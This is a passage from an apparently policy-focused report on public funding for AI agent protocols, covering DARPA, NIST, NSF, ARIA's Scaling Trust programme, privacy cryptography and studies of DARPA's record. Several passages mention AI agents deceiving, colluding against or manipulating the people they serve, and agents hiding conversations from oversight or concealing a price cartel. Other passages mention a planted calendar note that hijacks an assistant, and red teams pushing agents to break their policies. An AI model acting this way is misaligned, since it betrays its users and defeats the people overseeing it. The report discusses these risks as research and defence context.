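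TCP/IP was also valuable because everyone used the same rules for every purpose, whereas MATHBAC's catalogue is supposed to list the best protocol for each type of task. A pattern that suits the design of optical devices may be useless to a chemist. But a laboratory that adopts a better pattern benefits immediately, even if no other laboratory does, so MATHBAC's results would avoid the adoption problem that held back DNSSEC and BGPsec.

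A closer precedent is the IMPs' routing inside the ARPANET. Better routing made the network faster, but it did not connect anyone new. MATHBAC could do something similar for teams of agents, which could keep using A2A to carry their messages.

Some of the work may still be useful for agents with different owners. A company can't inspect the latent space of another company's agent, but it could use a method that predicts an agent's behaviour from its inputs and outputs alone. A reliable test of whether an agent has understood a message would help almost anyone. But MATHBAC's tests cover only scientific tasks, so somebody else would have to find out whether the methods still work when an agent has a reason to hide how it behaves.

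### DARPA's other research on AI

The UCLA award belongs to Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), which funds AI that does mathematics rather than the mathematical study of AI that MATHBAC supports. According to UCLA Samueli, expMath aims to develop "an AI co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. The mathematician Terence Tao is on the UCLA team. NYU is one of 13 teams in the first group, and Brachfeld (2026), in *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*, reports a $2.6 million project at the University of Maryland and MIT. expMath has little to do with protocols, but it shows that DARPA is willing to fund basic AI research in a field with no immediate military product.

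In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave DARPA a task closer to the security of agents. The plan called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA with NSF and a centre at NIST. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Control means keeping a system within limits even if it tries to exceed them, and adversarial robustness means withstanding inputs designed to mislead it. A robust model would ignore the planted note in Maria's calendar. The plan set priorities but did not itself provide money.

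DARPA has also asked small businesses to study agents whose interests may conflict. Granted's *DARPA & Defense* (2026), a blog for grant applicants, describes a call for a simulated auction market that would measure whether AI agents deceive, collude or manipulate the people they serve. A company can get $300,000 for a first phase, or $1.8 million if it goes straight to the second. The measurements must be made only from outside the agents, which avoids the difficulty with FIPA's belief-based rules. The winner would build a way to detect cheating in a market but would not design the rules that agents follow there.

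## NIST, the National Science Foundation and Britain's ARIA: other public routes

DARPA excluded from MATHBAC problems like those in Maria's dental booking, such as how one agent can trust what a stranger's agent tells it. Three civilian public bodies have taken up parts of these problems. NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, brings companies together and publishes guidance. NSF pays for open academic research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copies much of DARPA's method without its military purpose and has a £49.8 million programme on agents that have different owners and no reason to trust one another.

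### NIST: guidance that companies may ignore

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work. NIST holds meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes "voluntary guidelines" for the companies that set the standards. It talks to developers about what stops agent protocols from working together. It also researches how agents prove their identity and how to test their security.

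NIST began the Initiative by asking for comments on the security of agents by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. In the paper, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed working with companies to build demonstrations from existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. One problem is delegation. If Maria's assistant uses her token to read her calendar, the calendar company's log may show only that someone with Maria's permission read it. After a mistake, the company would want to know which agent acted, for whom, and what that person had allowed it to do.

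No company has to follow the resulting guidance. NIST can also issue a Federal Information Processing Standard, which can bind federal agencies once the Commerce Secretary approves it. GOSIP was one, but agencies largely avoided complying with it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) did far better. NIST invited designs in 1997. Fifteen teams from several countries submitted entries, which NIST did not need to pay for, and spent the next few years trying to break one another's work. NIST picked a Belgian design in 2000. Federal agencies had to use it, and almost everyone else chose to because it was free and had survived public attack by leading cryptographers. The precedent is encouraging for agent identity, but only once there are several finished designs to choose from.

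NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, but it has ties to the military because it consults the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, on cryptography. In 2014 it dropped a method of generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. That history might make a foreign company wary when NIST recommends a way for AI agents to prove who they are. One stated aim of the Initiative, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", could also make its proposals harder to promote at international standards meetings.

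NIST's budget is well over $1 billion a year, but that covers work ranging from atomic clocks to fire safety. NIST's outline of the Initiative gives no figure for spending on agents.

### The National Science Foundation: a large budget under threat

NSF has roughly twice DARPA's budget. Congress gave it about $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, slightly less than the year before, to cover nearly all of science and engineering. The White House had asked for $3.9 billion. NSF's 2027 funding is held up by the same delay as DARPA's.

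Congress refused most of the cut requested for 2026, so NSF can still pay for protocol research. The threat of cuts still does some damage, because a university group that wants to spend five years on agent identity has to hire students at the start, and NSF cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025. If a cut that large did go through, new subjects would probably suffer most, because existing grants and facilities are funded first.

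NSF's part in the Initiative is to invest in open-source projects, including agent protocols, through its Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems programme. Under an earlier version of the programme, NSF paid for the organisation around a piece of free software, not for writing the software. A team could use the money to set rules for accepting changes, recruit contributors or plan how to fix security faults. Such funding is unusual and useful, though the awards were small, at most $1.5 million over two years. It might help a protocol from a university, but MCP and A2A hardly need it because the Agentic AI Foundation's members back them.

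NSF has also paid for more radical work on networks. In 2010 it gave four teams up to $8 million each to design replacements for the internet's basic architecture. The teams produced working code and many papers, but the internet still runs on IP. NSF had more influence with NSFNET, where it bought lines and connections and told universities which protocol to use on them. Its grants for agent protocols don't include a network where it could set the protocol in this way.

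### ARIA and Scaling Trust

Parliament created ARIA in 2022 with £800 million for its first years. Like a DARPA programme manager, an ARIA programme director designs a programme and guides which projects are chosen, with advice from outside experts. Alex Obadia, who directs ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, co-founded a company that builds software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2025), the programme's founding document, separates three things a useful agent needs: it must be clever enough for the task, it must want what its user wants, and it must be able to deal with others who want something else. ARIA leaves the first two to industry. It divides the third into four jobs, which Maria's booking can illustrate:

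1. **Requirements.** Maria says "don't tell them more than they need". The agent must turn this into a precise policy: it may share her name and a free time, but not her other appointments.
2. **Negotiation.** The practice wants a deposit and a phone number. The agents must find terms that both policies allow.
3. **Security reasoning.** The agents choose or design a protocol that carries out those terms, so that neither has to take the other's word.
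4. **Reporting.** Maria gets a short account of what her agent agreed to, with evidence that she or somebody else can check.

MCP and A2A have fixed rules that people wrote in advance. ARIA hopes that agents will eventually write a suitable protocol for each encounter and prove that it is secure. It describes four levels of skill: an assistant advises a human, an orchestrator combines known methods, an engineer builds new protocols, and a researcher invents new cryptography. If agents could write secure protocols themselves, committees would have less reason to settle every detail, although strangers' agents would still need a common way to start communicating.

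The awards are fairly small. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offered £200,000 to £2 million for tools, over three months to a year. For fundamental research, it planned three centres at £2–3 million each and up to a dozen smaller projects, lasting six to eighteen months. Applications opened on 10 February and closed six weeks later, and contracts were to be signed by 12 June, while DARPA has moved more slowly with MATHBAC.

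By autumn ARIA had seven teams working on tools, according to its *Funded projects*. One, called Dovetail, is working on the automated design of interaction protocols. Another, at Edinburgh, is building a security reasoner. Only two teams were working on theory, far fewer than planned, and ARIA was still taking applications for the research centres.

### Two banks and a shared suspect

One challenge ARIA is considering gives each agent a private list. The agents gain points for finding what their lists have in common and lose points if either learns anything else. For example, suppose two banks each keep a list of accounts they suspect of fraud. They want to know which accounts they both suspect, but neither may tell the other about the rest of its customers.

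Scrambling the account numbers with a public formula and comparing the results wouldn't keep the banks' lists private. If account numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, so either bank could scramble them all in seconds and look up every entry on the other's list.

Cryptographers have had a better method, private set intersection, since the 1980s. In an example with very small numbers, North Bank suspects accounts 5, 9 and 12, and South Bank suspects 9, 15 and 20. North Bank picks a secret number, 3, and South Bank picks 7.

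1. North Bank raises each of its account numbers to the power 3, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. For account 9, 9³ is 729, which is 7 × 101 plus 22, so it sends 22. It shuffles the list before sending it.
2. South Bank does the same to its own list with the power 7.
3. Each bank applies its own secret power to the list it has received and returns the results in the same order.
4. Both banks now have both lists, with both secrets applied, and look for matches.

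| Account | North Bank sends | South Bank sends | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | – | 16 |
| 9 | 22 | 13 | **76** |
| 12 | 11 | – | 29 |
| 15 | – | 99 | 93 |
| 20 | – | 33 | 82 |

The method works because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Both (9³)⁷ and (9⁷)³ equal 9²¹, so account 9 becomes 76 either way. North Bank also sees 93 and 82, but it can't turn them back into account numbers without South Bank's secret.

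With numbers this small, it could try every possible secret. Real systems can use numbers hundreds of digits long, which leaves too many secrets to try, and they scramble the account numbers first to remove simple patterns. Each bank still learns how long the other's list is.

ARIA's challenge would give the agents the lists and the scoring rule without naming the method. ARIA wants to see whether they work out that cryptography would help and use it properly, which tests judgement more than mathematics. A language model that can describe the method may still send its whole list to the other agent if that agent asks for it.

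South Bank could also cheat by putting a thousand innocent customers on its list to find out whether North Bank suspects any of them. The protocol can't detect this, because it correctly compares whatever lists it is given. Limiting the length of the list would help, but North Bank needs evidence that each entry is genuine.

### Proving that steel is clean

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) at Cambridge, which has £2.4 million from ARIA, is working on evidence of that kind. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its firm is solvent and has a low carbon footprint, but the records that would prove this are confidential. Today a human auditor would check them, which is slow and expensive.

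CCTI's main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The supplier's computer runs an agreed calculation on the private records and produces a short proof that the answer is, say, "yes". The buyer can check the proof quickly, and learns nothing about the records except that they met certain conditions and that the calculation was done correctly on them.

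Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, takes the example of a steelmaker that claims to use renewable electricity and hydrogen made with it, instead of a coal-fired blast furnace. A sample of the steel can't settle this, because the metal carries no trace of where the electricity came from. But the firm's purchases leave records:

1. The steelmaker downloads its transactions from its bank. A tool called TLSNotary proves that the list really came from the bank's website.
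2. It matches each payment to a digital invoice, which says what it bought and with what emissions. The hydrogen supplier's invoice comes with a similar proof about the hydrogen.
3. The agreed calculation checks that the firm bought enough clean electricity and hydrogen for the steel it sold, that it bought no coke (the coal product that blast furnaces burn), and that it isn't reselling somebody else's steel.
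4. The buyer's agent receives the proof. It doesn't see the prices, the suppliers' names or the bank balance.

Suppose each tonne needs 4 megawatt-hours of electricity and the firm sold 1,000 tonnes. The calculation adds up the electricity on the invoices and gives "yes" only if the total is at least 4,000 megawatt-hours. The buyer never learns the exact total.

Kleppmann and Madhavapeddy had already designed a similar scheme for data centres in *Emission Impossible* (2025). The scheme passes emissions figures from energy suppliers through cloud companies to their customers. Kleppmann says they chose data centres partly because they could leave out complications such as the emissions from making the hardware.

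Proving that the steelmaker bought no coke looks much harder than proving that it bought electricity. A bank can vouch for every payment from one account, but the firm may have an account at another bank or buy coke through a subsidiary. Somebody has to vouch that the records are complete, which may again require an auditor, though perhaps for a smaller job. The buyer also has to trust the bank and whoever measured the emissions on the invoice. Kleppmann calls the result compelling evidence, which seems fair if he means that a fraud would need several accomplices.

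Maria's €50 fee for a missed appointment is an easier case because her signature on the terms would be enough. AP2 already provides something close to such a signature for payments. The work at CCTI matters most for claims about facts that no single person can sign for.

DARPA has also funded zero-knowledge proofs, through a programme called SIEVE, which ARIA cites in its account of how such cryptography is becoming practical. The agencies therefore differ in focus rather than expertise. ARIA has asked what AI agents could do with these proofs in ordinary commerce, a question further from DARPA's mission.

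### An economy to attack

ARIA plans to test the tools in a competition called the Arena, open to teams from anywhere. In each challenge, an agent gets a task and a security policy, and it earns separate scores for finishing the task (utility) and keeping to the policy (security). Both scores are necessary because an agent could avoid leaks by refusing to speak to anyone, or close deals quickly by handing over every document. Some contestants will be red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies.

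The prize pool starts at £8 million. Under the call, ARIA would set aside £250,000 a quarter for the individual challenges and award £1 million for each season.

The plans have since grown to include a physical space in Britain where agents would run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* website. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects early 2027, so no results yet show whether any of the tools withstand attack.

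ARIA argues that no AI company could run such a contest neutrally. The argument is persuasive up to a point, since a company that sells agents would gain from a test its own agents pass. ARIA will enter an agent and a red team itself, but as a baseline for the others. MATHBAC's tests involve no opponents. The Arena could therefore test how a protocol holds up when the agent on the other side is trying to defeat it, which neither DARPA nor the Agentic AI Foundation's member companies are well placed to do.

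One objection to the whole design is that an agent's security can't be separated from its judgment as neatly as ARIA supposes. If Maria's assistant reads a planted note and concludes that she wants her medical history sent to a stranger, it may send the history with flawless encryption. ARIA intends to fund defences against this sort of manipulation, but even a perfect protocol will protect an agent with poor judgment from only some of its mistakes.

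ARIA raises the possibility that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people. Its list of new abilities that agents might use includes hiding the true nature of a conversation from oversight. The proofs that let a steelmaker keep its prices private could also help two pricing agents hide a cartel. ARIA plans to set up an oversight board for the challenges and ban uses that could lead to surveillance, but neither measure would control what others do with the code after its release.

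### Who may use the results

Teams must release all software from the tools and research projects under two permissive open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use it, change it and sell products based on it. Teams keep what they owned beforehand, and in exceptional circumstances they can ask ARIA not to publish a result. Arena contestants may keep their agents secret during a season, but must release a winning agent to collect the prize. ARIA's founding document proposed making work open by default after 60 days, with delays for unfixed security flaws.

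These terms are much closer to those of Berkeley Unix than MATHBAC's are. ARIA says it chose them because companies won't build on tools somebody else owns. It also plans a separate funding round for adoption, expected in mid-2027, which could pay for engineers to work inside partner companies and fit the tools to real problems. BBN had no such help when it ran out of carriers willing to test S-BGP.

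Open code raises a problem for a national agency, because British taxpayers pay for work that benefits companies everywhere. This is the spillover argument applied to countries instead of firms. ARIA mainly funds teams based in Britain, and it admits it has not worked out how the country would capture some of the value. The United States had less reason to worry about this in the 1980s, when most computer companies were American.

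### Comparing the three

| | NIST | NSF | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Measurement and standards | Open academic research | High-risk research with a large possible payoff |
| Independence from the military | Civilian, but consults the NSA on cryptography | Civilian | Civilian |
| Money | No figure given for the Initiative | About $8.75 billion in 2026, for all fields | £49.8 million for Scaling Trust |
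| Work on agent protocols | Guidance, research and a proposed demonstration | Support for open-source projects | Tools, theory and the Arena |
| Time horizon | Decades, for a successful standard | Often three to five years a grant | Three to eighteen months a project, with possible renewal |
| Link to standards bodies | Takes part directly | Helps NIST widen participation | None in its published plans |

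ARIA's projects are surprisingly short for an agency devoted to ambitious research. ARIA says a quarterly rhythm suits the pace of AI, and that may well be true for tools, given how quickly guides to A2A went out of date. But eighteen months is very little time to found a new branch of cryptography. Renewing the projects could fix that, if the programme director and the funding are still in place.

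Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, names ARIA's thesis as an inspiration for its own call for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting agents. Publishing a thesis costs little, and its ideas can spread faster than code. But a British team with a working protocol would still need somebody to adopt it, and could take the design to the IETF or to the eight companies that vote on A2A.

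## What studies say about DARPA's record

ARIA is one of many copies of DARPA. Since 2002, the US government has set up its own versions for homeland security, intelligence and energy. DARPA's appeal as a model comes mostly from histories of its successes. Few researchers have tried to measure how often the agency succeeds or whether another funder would have done as well, and much of the evidence concerns federal research funding in general.

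### Seven lessons from computing

The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), a chapter of its study of computing research, draws mainly on five case studies: relational databases, the internet, theoretical computer science, artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Its lessons, in shortened form, are:

1. Government can support long-range research that companies can't sustain.
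2. It can pay for large systems, which raise new research questions and create communities of researchers.
3. It can carry on with ideas that companies invented and then neglected.
4. Several funding agencies are better than one.
5. Programme managers need strong technical judgement and the freedom to change course.
6. Collaboration between universities and industry speeds up commercial use.
7. Funding agencies have to reorganise as national needs change.

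Relational databases, which store data in tables, illustrate the third and fourth lessons. Ted Codd did the early work at IBM, but the company saw it as a threat to its existing database products. Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley then built their own system, Ingres, with public money from NSF, the Air Force and the Navy, and gave away the source code. Relational databases became a multibillion-dollar industry. DARPA had turned Stonebraker down because the Pentagon was already paying for other database research, so Ingres might never have started if DARPA had been the only funder.

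The National Research Council reports that federal spending on computer science research grew from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, and that it has covered about 70% of university research in the field since the 1970s. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and over 900 in 1995. A patent analysis commissioned by the council found that more than half of the papers cited in computing patent applications acknowledged government funding. Because the government funds most university research in the field, most academic papers will acknowledge it whether or not the money was well spent.

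The council chose five fields that had flourished, all of which had received federal money, and didn't look for a field that had received plenty of money and produced little. It does include an important case of mostly private development, the personal computer, which came largely from Xerox and Apple, although federal funding helped with early ideas such as the mouse. It also concedes that history can't show what would have happened without federal support.

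The council treats failure generously. SAGE, an Air Force computer system built to warn of Soviet bombers, was nearly obsolete when it was finished because missiles had become the greater threat. The council still counts it as a great benefit to computing, since it trained a generation of engineers and produced a new kind of computer memory. That seems right about SAGE, but applying the same standard to every project makes an agency's record very hard to fault, because people learn something from almost any expensive project.

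### How programme managers connect researchers

Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* examines what DARPA's programme managers do. It draws mainly on fifty interviews from 2006 to 2008 with DARPA officials, company staff and professors. The interviewees had worked on four computer chip technologies funded by the agency's microsystems office.

One DARPA programme manager recalled how he came to fund silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Jason Woo of UCLA showed him a graph of how the material's electrical properties changed with the amount of germanium, but it had only two points. The manager told Woo that "two dots don't make a program", and Woo faxed him a chart with a third point the next day. The manager sent Woo a small sum, then called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that Meyerson was studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. The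 manager already knew of similar work by Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the chip materials company AmberWave.

Fitzgerald and Meyerson had never published or patented anything together, and leading scientists tend to guard their early results. DARPA made the researchers it funded present their work at workshops, so each heard what the other was doing. Its funding also served as an endorsement. IBM began spending its own money on the material, and a professor told Fuchs that NSF was more willing to support an idea once DARPA had. The researchers came up with the ideas, and the DARPA manager, who knew what each was working on, could pay them to go in the same direction.

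Fuchs's study is good evidence of how the office worked, but weaker evidence that its work changed the outcome. Two of the four technologies had already reached mass production when she chose them, and she did not compare them with similar technologies that had no DARPA manager. She found many of her interviewees through earlier ones, which helps in tracing a network of researchers but is a poor way to find people whom DARPA had overlooked. Still, one interviewee, an employee of a large computer company, said that most of the DARPA-funded work in its laboratories had never produced anything of commercial value.

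A new protocol can also need many more adopters than a new chip material. A programme manager who convinces IBM and Intel has won over a large part of the market for a chip material. DARPA also endorsed Secure BGP, but thousands of network operators who had never met the programme manager had to adopt it.

### Military relevance and the universities

DARPA's priorities have changed several times. In the early 1960s its director, Jack Ruina, put scientific merit ahead of immediate military use. During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in the defence authorisation law for 1970, barring the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to "a specific military function". Congress loosened the wording a year later, but Fuchs writes that the amendment's effect lasted longer because defence agencies began to favour work with quicker results.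 George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, required answers to six questions in every proposal, including how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be.

Basic work on protocols continued despite these demands. DARPA ordered the ARPANET before the amendment, but it paid for TCP/IP afterwards, and some of the most important tests took place under Heilmeier. The military wanted to connect radio and satellite networks, which gave the designers a hard problem with a general solution. Protocols may suffer less than other fields from a test of military relevance, since armies and universities both need to join networks that were not designed to work together.

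The second large shift came under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. According to Fuchs, DARPA's total funding stayed roughly constant, but the universities' share fell by nearly half. Markoff (2005) reported the figures for computer science in *Pentagon Redirects Its Research Dollars*, a New York Times article based on DARPA's answers to a Senate committee.

| | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
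| DARPA spending on computer science research | $546 million | $583 million |
| Part that went to universities | $214 million | $123 million |
| Universities' share | 39% | 21% |

DARPA also changed its funding terms. It classified more of its research and placed more limits on foreign researchers. Teams had to pass "go/no-go" reviews, typically after six to nine months, to keep their funding. Many calls for proposals did not let universities or small start-ups lead a bid, so they had to join teams led by established companies. Computer scientists complained loudly that DARPA was no longer the agency that had built their field.

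Tether's defence was that DARPA existed to carry discoveries into military use, which he called "bridging the gap", a phrase the agency added to its logo. Fuchs partly supports him, finding that programme managers still brought people together, funded common themes and endorsed new directions, but now mostly among companies. The computer industry had closed many of its research laboratories and split into specialised firms that struggled to plan together. One company employee told her that the firm could not plan more than six months ahead, although the computing power it wanted was ten years away.

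That defence is reasonable for chips but weaker for open protocols, which need outsiders to read, criticise and adopt them. University College London helped to implement TCP, and TCP's designers borrowed from a French network. Classified work or a ban on foreign participants would have ruled out both kinds of help. The change in DARPA's priorities also affected the agent languages when DAML turned towards military applications in 2002.

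### Which fields suit the model

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues (2019) ask when governments should copy DARPA. They define the model by its administrative freedom and its powerful programme directors. They think it suits research that serves a definite mission, in a field where good ideas are going to waste and the technology is still at the start of its "S-curve", named for the way performance often rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off over time.

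Packet switching fitted this description well in 1968, because it served a definite purpose and the telephone industry had neglected it. The main obstacle to secure routing in 2000 was adoption, which even skillful selection of research projects would not have removed, so it fitted less well.

The argument rests on the experience of DARPA and its imitators and is plausible, but the researchers do not test whether such agencies do better in the fields they recommend. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, two of them, Goldstein and Kearney, did use internal records from ARPA-E, the energy version of DARPA, to compare the projects that programme directors chose with those that outside reviewers' scores would have selected.

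ARPA-E directors tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. For example, a director might well pick a proposal that three reviewers scored 5, 5 and 1 out of 5 over one they scored 4, 4 and 4, even though the latter has the higher average. This confirms one claim by DARPA's admirers, that individual discretion leads to bolder choices than a panel's ranking. It doesn't show whether the bolder choices pay off, which takes many years to find out with energy projects.

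### The programmes that few people remember

From the mid-1990s, DARPA funded research on active networks, in which a packet could carry a small program for the routers along its path to run. Outside the field, this work is much less well known than DARPA's role in the internet. Carriers never adopted active networks. *The Road to SDN* (Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, 2013) attributes this to the lack of a pressing problem and of a clear path to deployment, although some of the ideas returned later in other programmable networks.

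Researchers usually study DARPA through case studies, such as Yerger (2024), a chapter in a book on industrial policy. Case studies can't show how many programmes failed unless somebody has kept count, so judging DARPA by them risks selection bias, the error of judging a whole group by members picked for their results. If one agency ran 20 programmes and another ran 200, and each produced five famous technologies, the first would have ten times the success rate, but histories of the ten technologies could read much the same.

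Even a full count of successes and failures would leave the role of luck unclear. Suppose each programme has an independent 1-in-200 chance of leading to something as important as the internet. An agency that runs 200 programmes would still have about a 37% chance of no such success (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37), so two equally good agencies could easily end up with opposite reputations. A low success rate wouldn't prove bad management either, because one success on that scale could be worth many times what the 199 failures cost.

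The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to count how many DARPA programmes had led to technology that somebody used. *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015) covered 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but the GAO couldn't report a reliable number because DARPA defined and assessed such transitions inconsistently. For example, DARPA had called OWL a transition success before W3C finished the language. Even a reliable number would have made DARPA's record look somewhat better than it was, because it would have left out programmes that DARPA ended early.

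GAO then examined ten programmes in detail and identified four conditions that helped technologies transition. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a connection to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. The others were working closely with likely users and achieving clear technical goals. Ten cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and demand is easier to recognise after a technology has succeeded. But the findings agree with BBN's experience of secure routing.

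### Putting a price on a free web server

Another approach is to estimate the value of public research results. This is difficult for software that people give away, because official statistics value an investment by what the buyer paid. *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (Greenstein and Nagle, 2014) studies one such program, Apache, a web server that sends web pages to people's browsers. Apache descends from a server written at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which NSF sponsored.

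In outline, their calculation goes like this:

1. Examine a 1% sample of the web servers in the United States that anyone on the internet can reach, and count those running Apache.
2. Multiply by 100 to estimate the national total.
3. Multiply the total by the price of comparable commercial software.

The estimated value of free software depends heavily on which commercial product counts as comparable. In a hypothetical example, a sample containing 30,000 Apache servers would imply 3 million in the country. The software would be worth $2.1 billion if the nearest commercial product cost $700, and $12 billion if it cost $4,000.

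Greenstein and Nagle's own estimate was between $2 billion and $12 billion, equal to 1.3% to 8.7% of the value of the packaged software that American businesses owned, according to official statistics. They conclude that the original federal investment in the internet had a very high rate of return. For rough comparison, NSF's whole university network cost about $200 million, a tenth of their lowest figure.

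*Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, a later study by Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, used much more data, covering over 200,000 medium and large American organisations between 2001 and 2018. It estimated the unmeasured value of web server software at more than $4.5 billion. This is within the earlier study's range, although the two studies cover different users and years.

There are several reasons to be careful with these sums. The method overstates the benefit to organisations that use a free server but would not have paid the market price of $700 for one, and understates it for those that would have paid more. Part of the value also comes from programmers outside the government, who spent years improving Apache. If Illinois had never written its server, people could have started from the one at CERN, the European physics laboratory where Berners-Lee worked at the time. That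 would make the return on the Illinois server much smaller, though CERN's money was public as well.

The estimate concerns DARPA only indirectly, because NSF sponsored the centre and DARPA paid for the underlying protocols. It is better evidence that open software can be worth a great deal without appearing in the accounts than that a DARPA programme manager should be in charge of such software.

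### Would the internet have come anyway?

The return on DARPA's money depends on what would have happened without it. In the Wall Street Journal in 2012, Gordon Crovitz took the extreme position that the government's launch of the internet is an "urban legend". He gave much of the credit to Xerox's laboratory and noted that the commercial web took off as the internet became fully private in 1995. Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* replied that Crovitz had misunderstood the technology, because the internet is essentially a set of protocols for connecting distant networks, while Xerox's Ethernet linked machines within a building. The reply is correct, and the 1995 timing is weak evidence for his view because the private carriers had inherited so much.

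*The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (McCloskey and Mingardi, 2020) responds to Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who credits public agencies with most of the important technologies in the iPhone, including the internet. McCloskey and Mingardi object that paying for one ingredient is different from creating the product. They argue that almost everything has some government money in its history, as it has some private money, and that entrepreneurs found the uses customers would pay for. This is a good reason not to credit DARPA with online shopping, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that DARPA paid for protocols that nobody else was then willing to develop on that scale.

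Langlois (2015) takes a similar view to McCloskey and Mingardi's in *The Internet as Collective Invention*, a short note on a history by Shane Greenstein, the economist who studied Apache. He describes government influence on the internet as "varied and uncoordinated", and the internet's development as a case of collective invention. The economic historian Robert Allen coined that term for nineteenth-century English ironmakers who told one another how their furnaces performed, so that each could improve on earlier designs. The Network Working Group's open notes fit the description well. But DARPA paid most of the group's members, and, unlike the ironmakers, the network had officials who could cut off computers that used an old protocol.

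The nearest thing to an experiment is a comparison with other countries. Mowery and Simcoe, in *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, compare the United States with Britain and France, which had packet-switching pioneers just as early. Donald Davies proposed a national British network in 1965. The government wanted quick commercial uses, which he couldn't promise, and his network never grew beyond a single node at his laboratory. The government's attempt to reorganise the British computer industry also led to the cancellation of a machine he had planned to use. In France, Louis Pouzin's network ran short of money and closed in 1978.

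Mowery and Simcoe attribute the Americans' success to having a much larger network, including many kinds of institution from the start, and DARPA often paying several groups to work on the same problem, rather than to being first. DARPA's computing office spent an average of roughly $70 million a year between 1964 and 1980, in 1987 prices. The contract for the ARPANET's IMPs had reached only about $5.5 million in total by 1972. Most of the money therefore went to other computing research, including the university departments whose students and staff wrote the protocols.

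Mowery and Simcoe say they lack figures for what each country spent on networking, which limits the comparison. The United States also differed from Europe in ways unrelated to research. Antitrust settlements kept AT&T out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix on easy terms. Local calls cost the same however long they lasted, so it was cheap to stay online by telephone. American companies' investment in information technology reached $542 billion in 1999, in 1996 prices. The United States paid for the early research but did not keep its lead in internet use. By the late 1990s, several Nordic countries had more internet hosts per person.

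The European networks were not independent of the American one either. As the ARPANET grew, researchers elsewhere had more to gain from joining it than from building a rival. Without DARPA, Pouzin's network might have attracted some of those users and perhaps more money.

Without DARPA, some form of open internetworking would probably still have arrived, but some years later and with telephone carriers having more say in its design. Abbate, in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*, explains that no company managed to dominate networking in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because customers preferred standards that no single supplier owned. Customers would have had that preference without DARPA, and OSI was an attempt to satisfy it, though it developed slowly and borrowed heavily from TCP/IP.

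## The case for and against giving AI protocol research to DARPA

Public money for agent protocols could fund much more than ways for agents to exchange messages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent infrastructure" for shared protocols and systems outside an agent that shape how it deals with others. The paper compares training an agent to teaching somebody to drive, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make a road safer for both good and bad drivers.

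Their catalogue sorts nine kinds of infrastructure into three groups by purpose: attributing actions to an agent or the person behind it, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. The last column summarizes what they expect about adoption.

| Group | Infrastructure | Example | Would companies adopt it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | A call from an agent carries a tag that leads to the person responsible | Probably, on platforms that already check identities |
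| Attribution | Certification | A hospital's agent shows that an auditor has checked how it deletes patient data | Mostly in regulated fields |
| Attribution | Agent ID | A number links an agent to the helpers it created | Only if other parties demand it |
| Interaction | Agent channel | A booking site gives agents a separate entrance, which it can close in an emergency | Probably, while agents still struggle with pages made for people |
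| Interaction | Oversight layer | An assistant stops and asks before making a large payment | Probably, but perhaps without controls that cost the seller money |
| Interaction | Communication protocol | A2A | Yes, if large companies back it |
| Interaction | Commitment device | A third party holds both agents' deposits until each has done its part | Probably, because both sides want the deal |
| Response | Incident reporting | A shop's agent reports a supplier's agent that sent it malicious instructions | Doubtful, because reports can embarrass developers |
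| Response | Rollback | A bank reverses a payment by a hijacked agent | Doubtful where sellers would bear the cost |

An agent can be bound to a person without the person's name becoming public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But certification can go badly wrong. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

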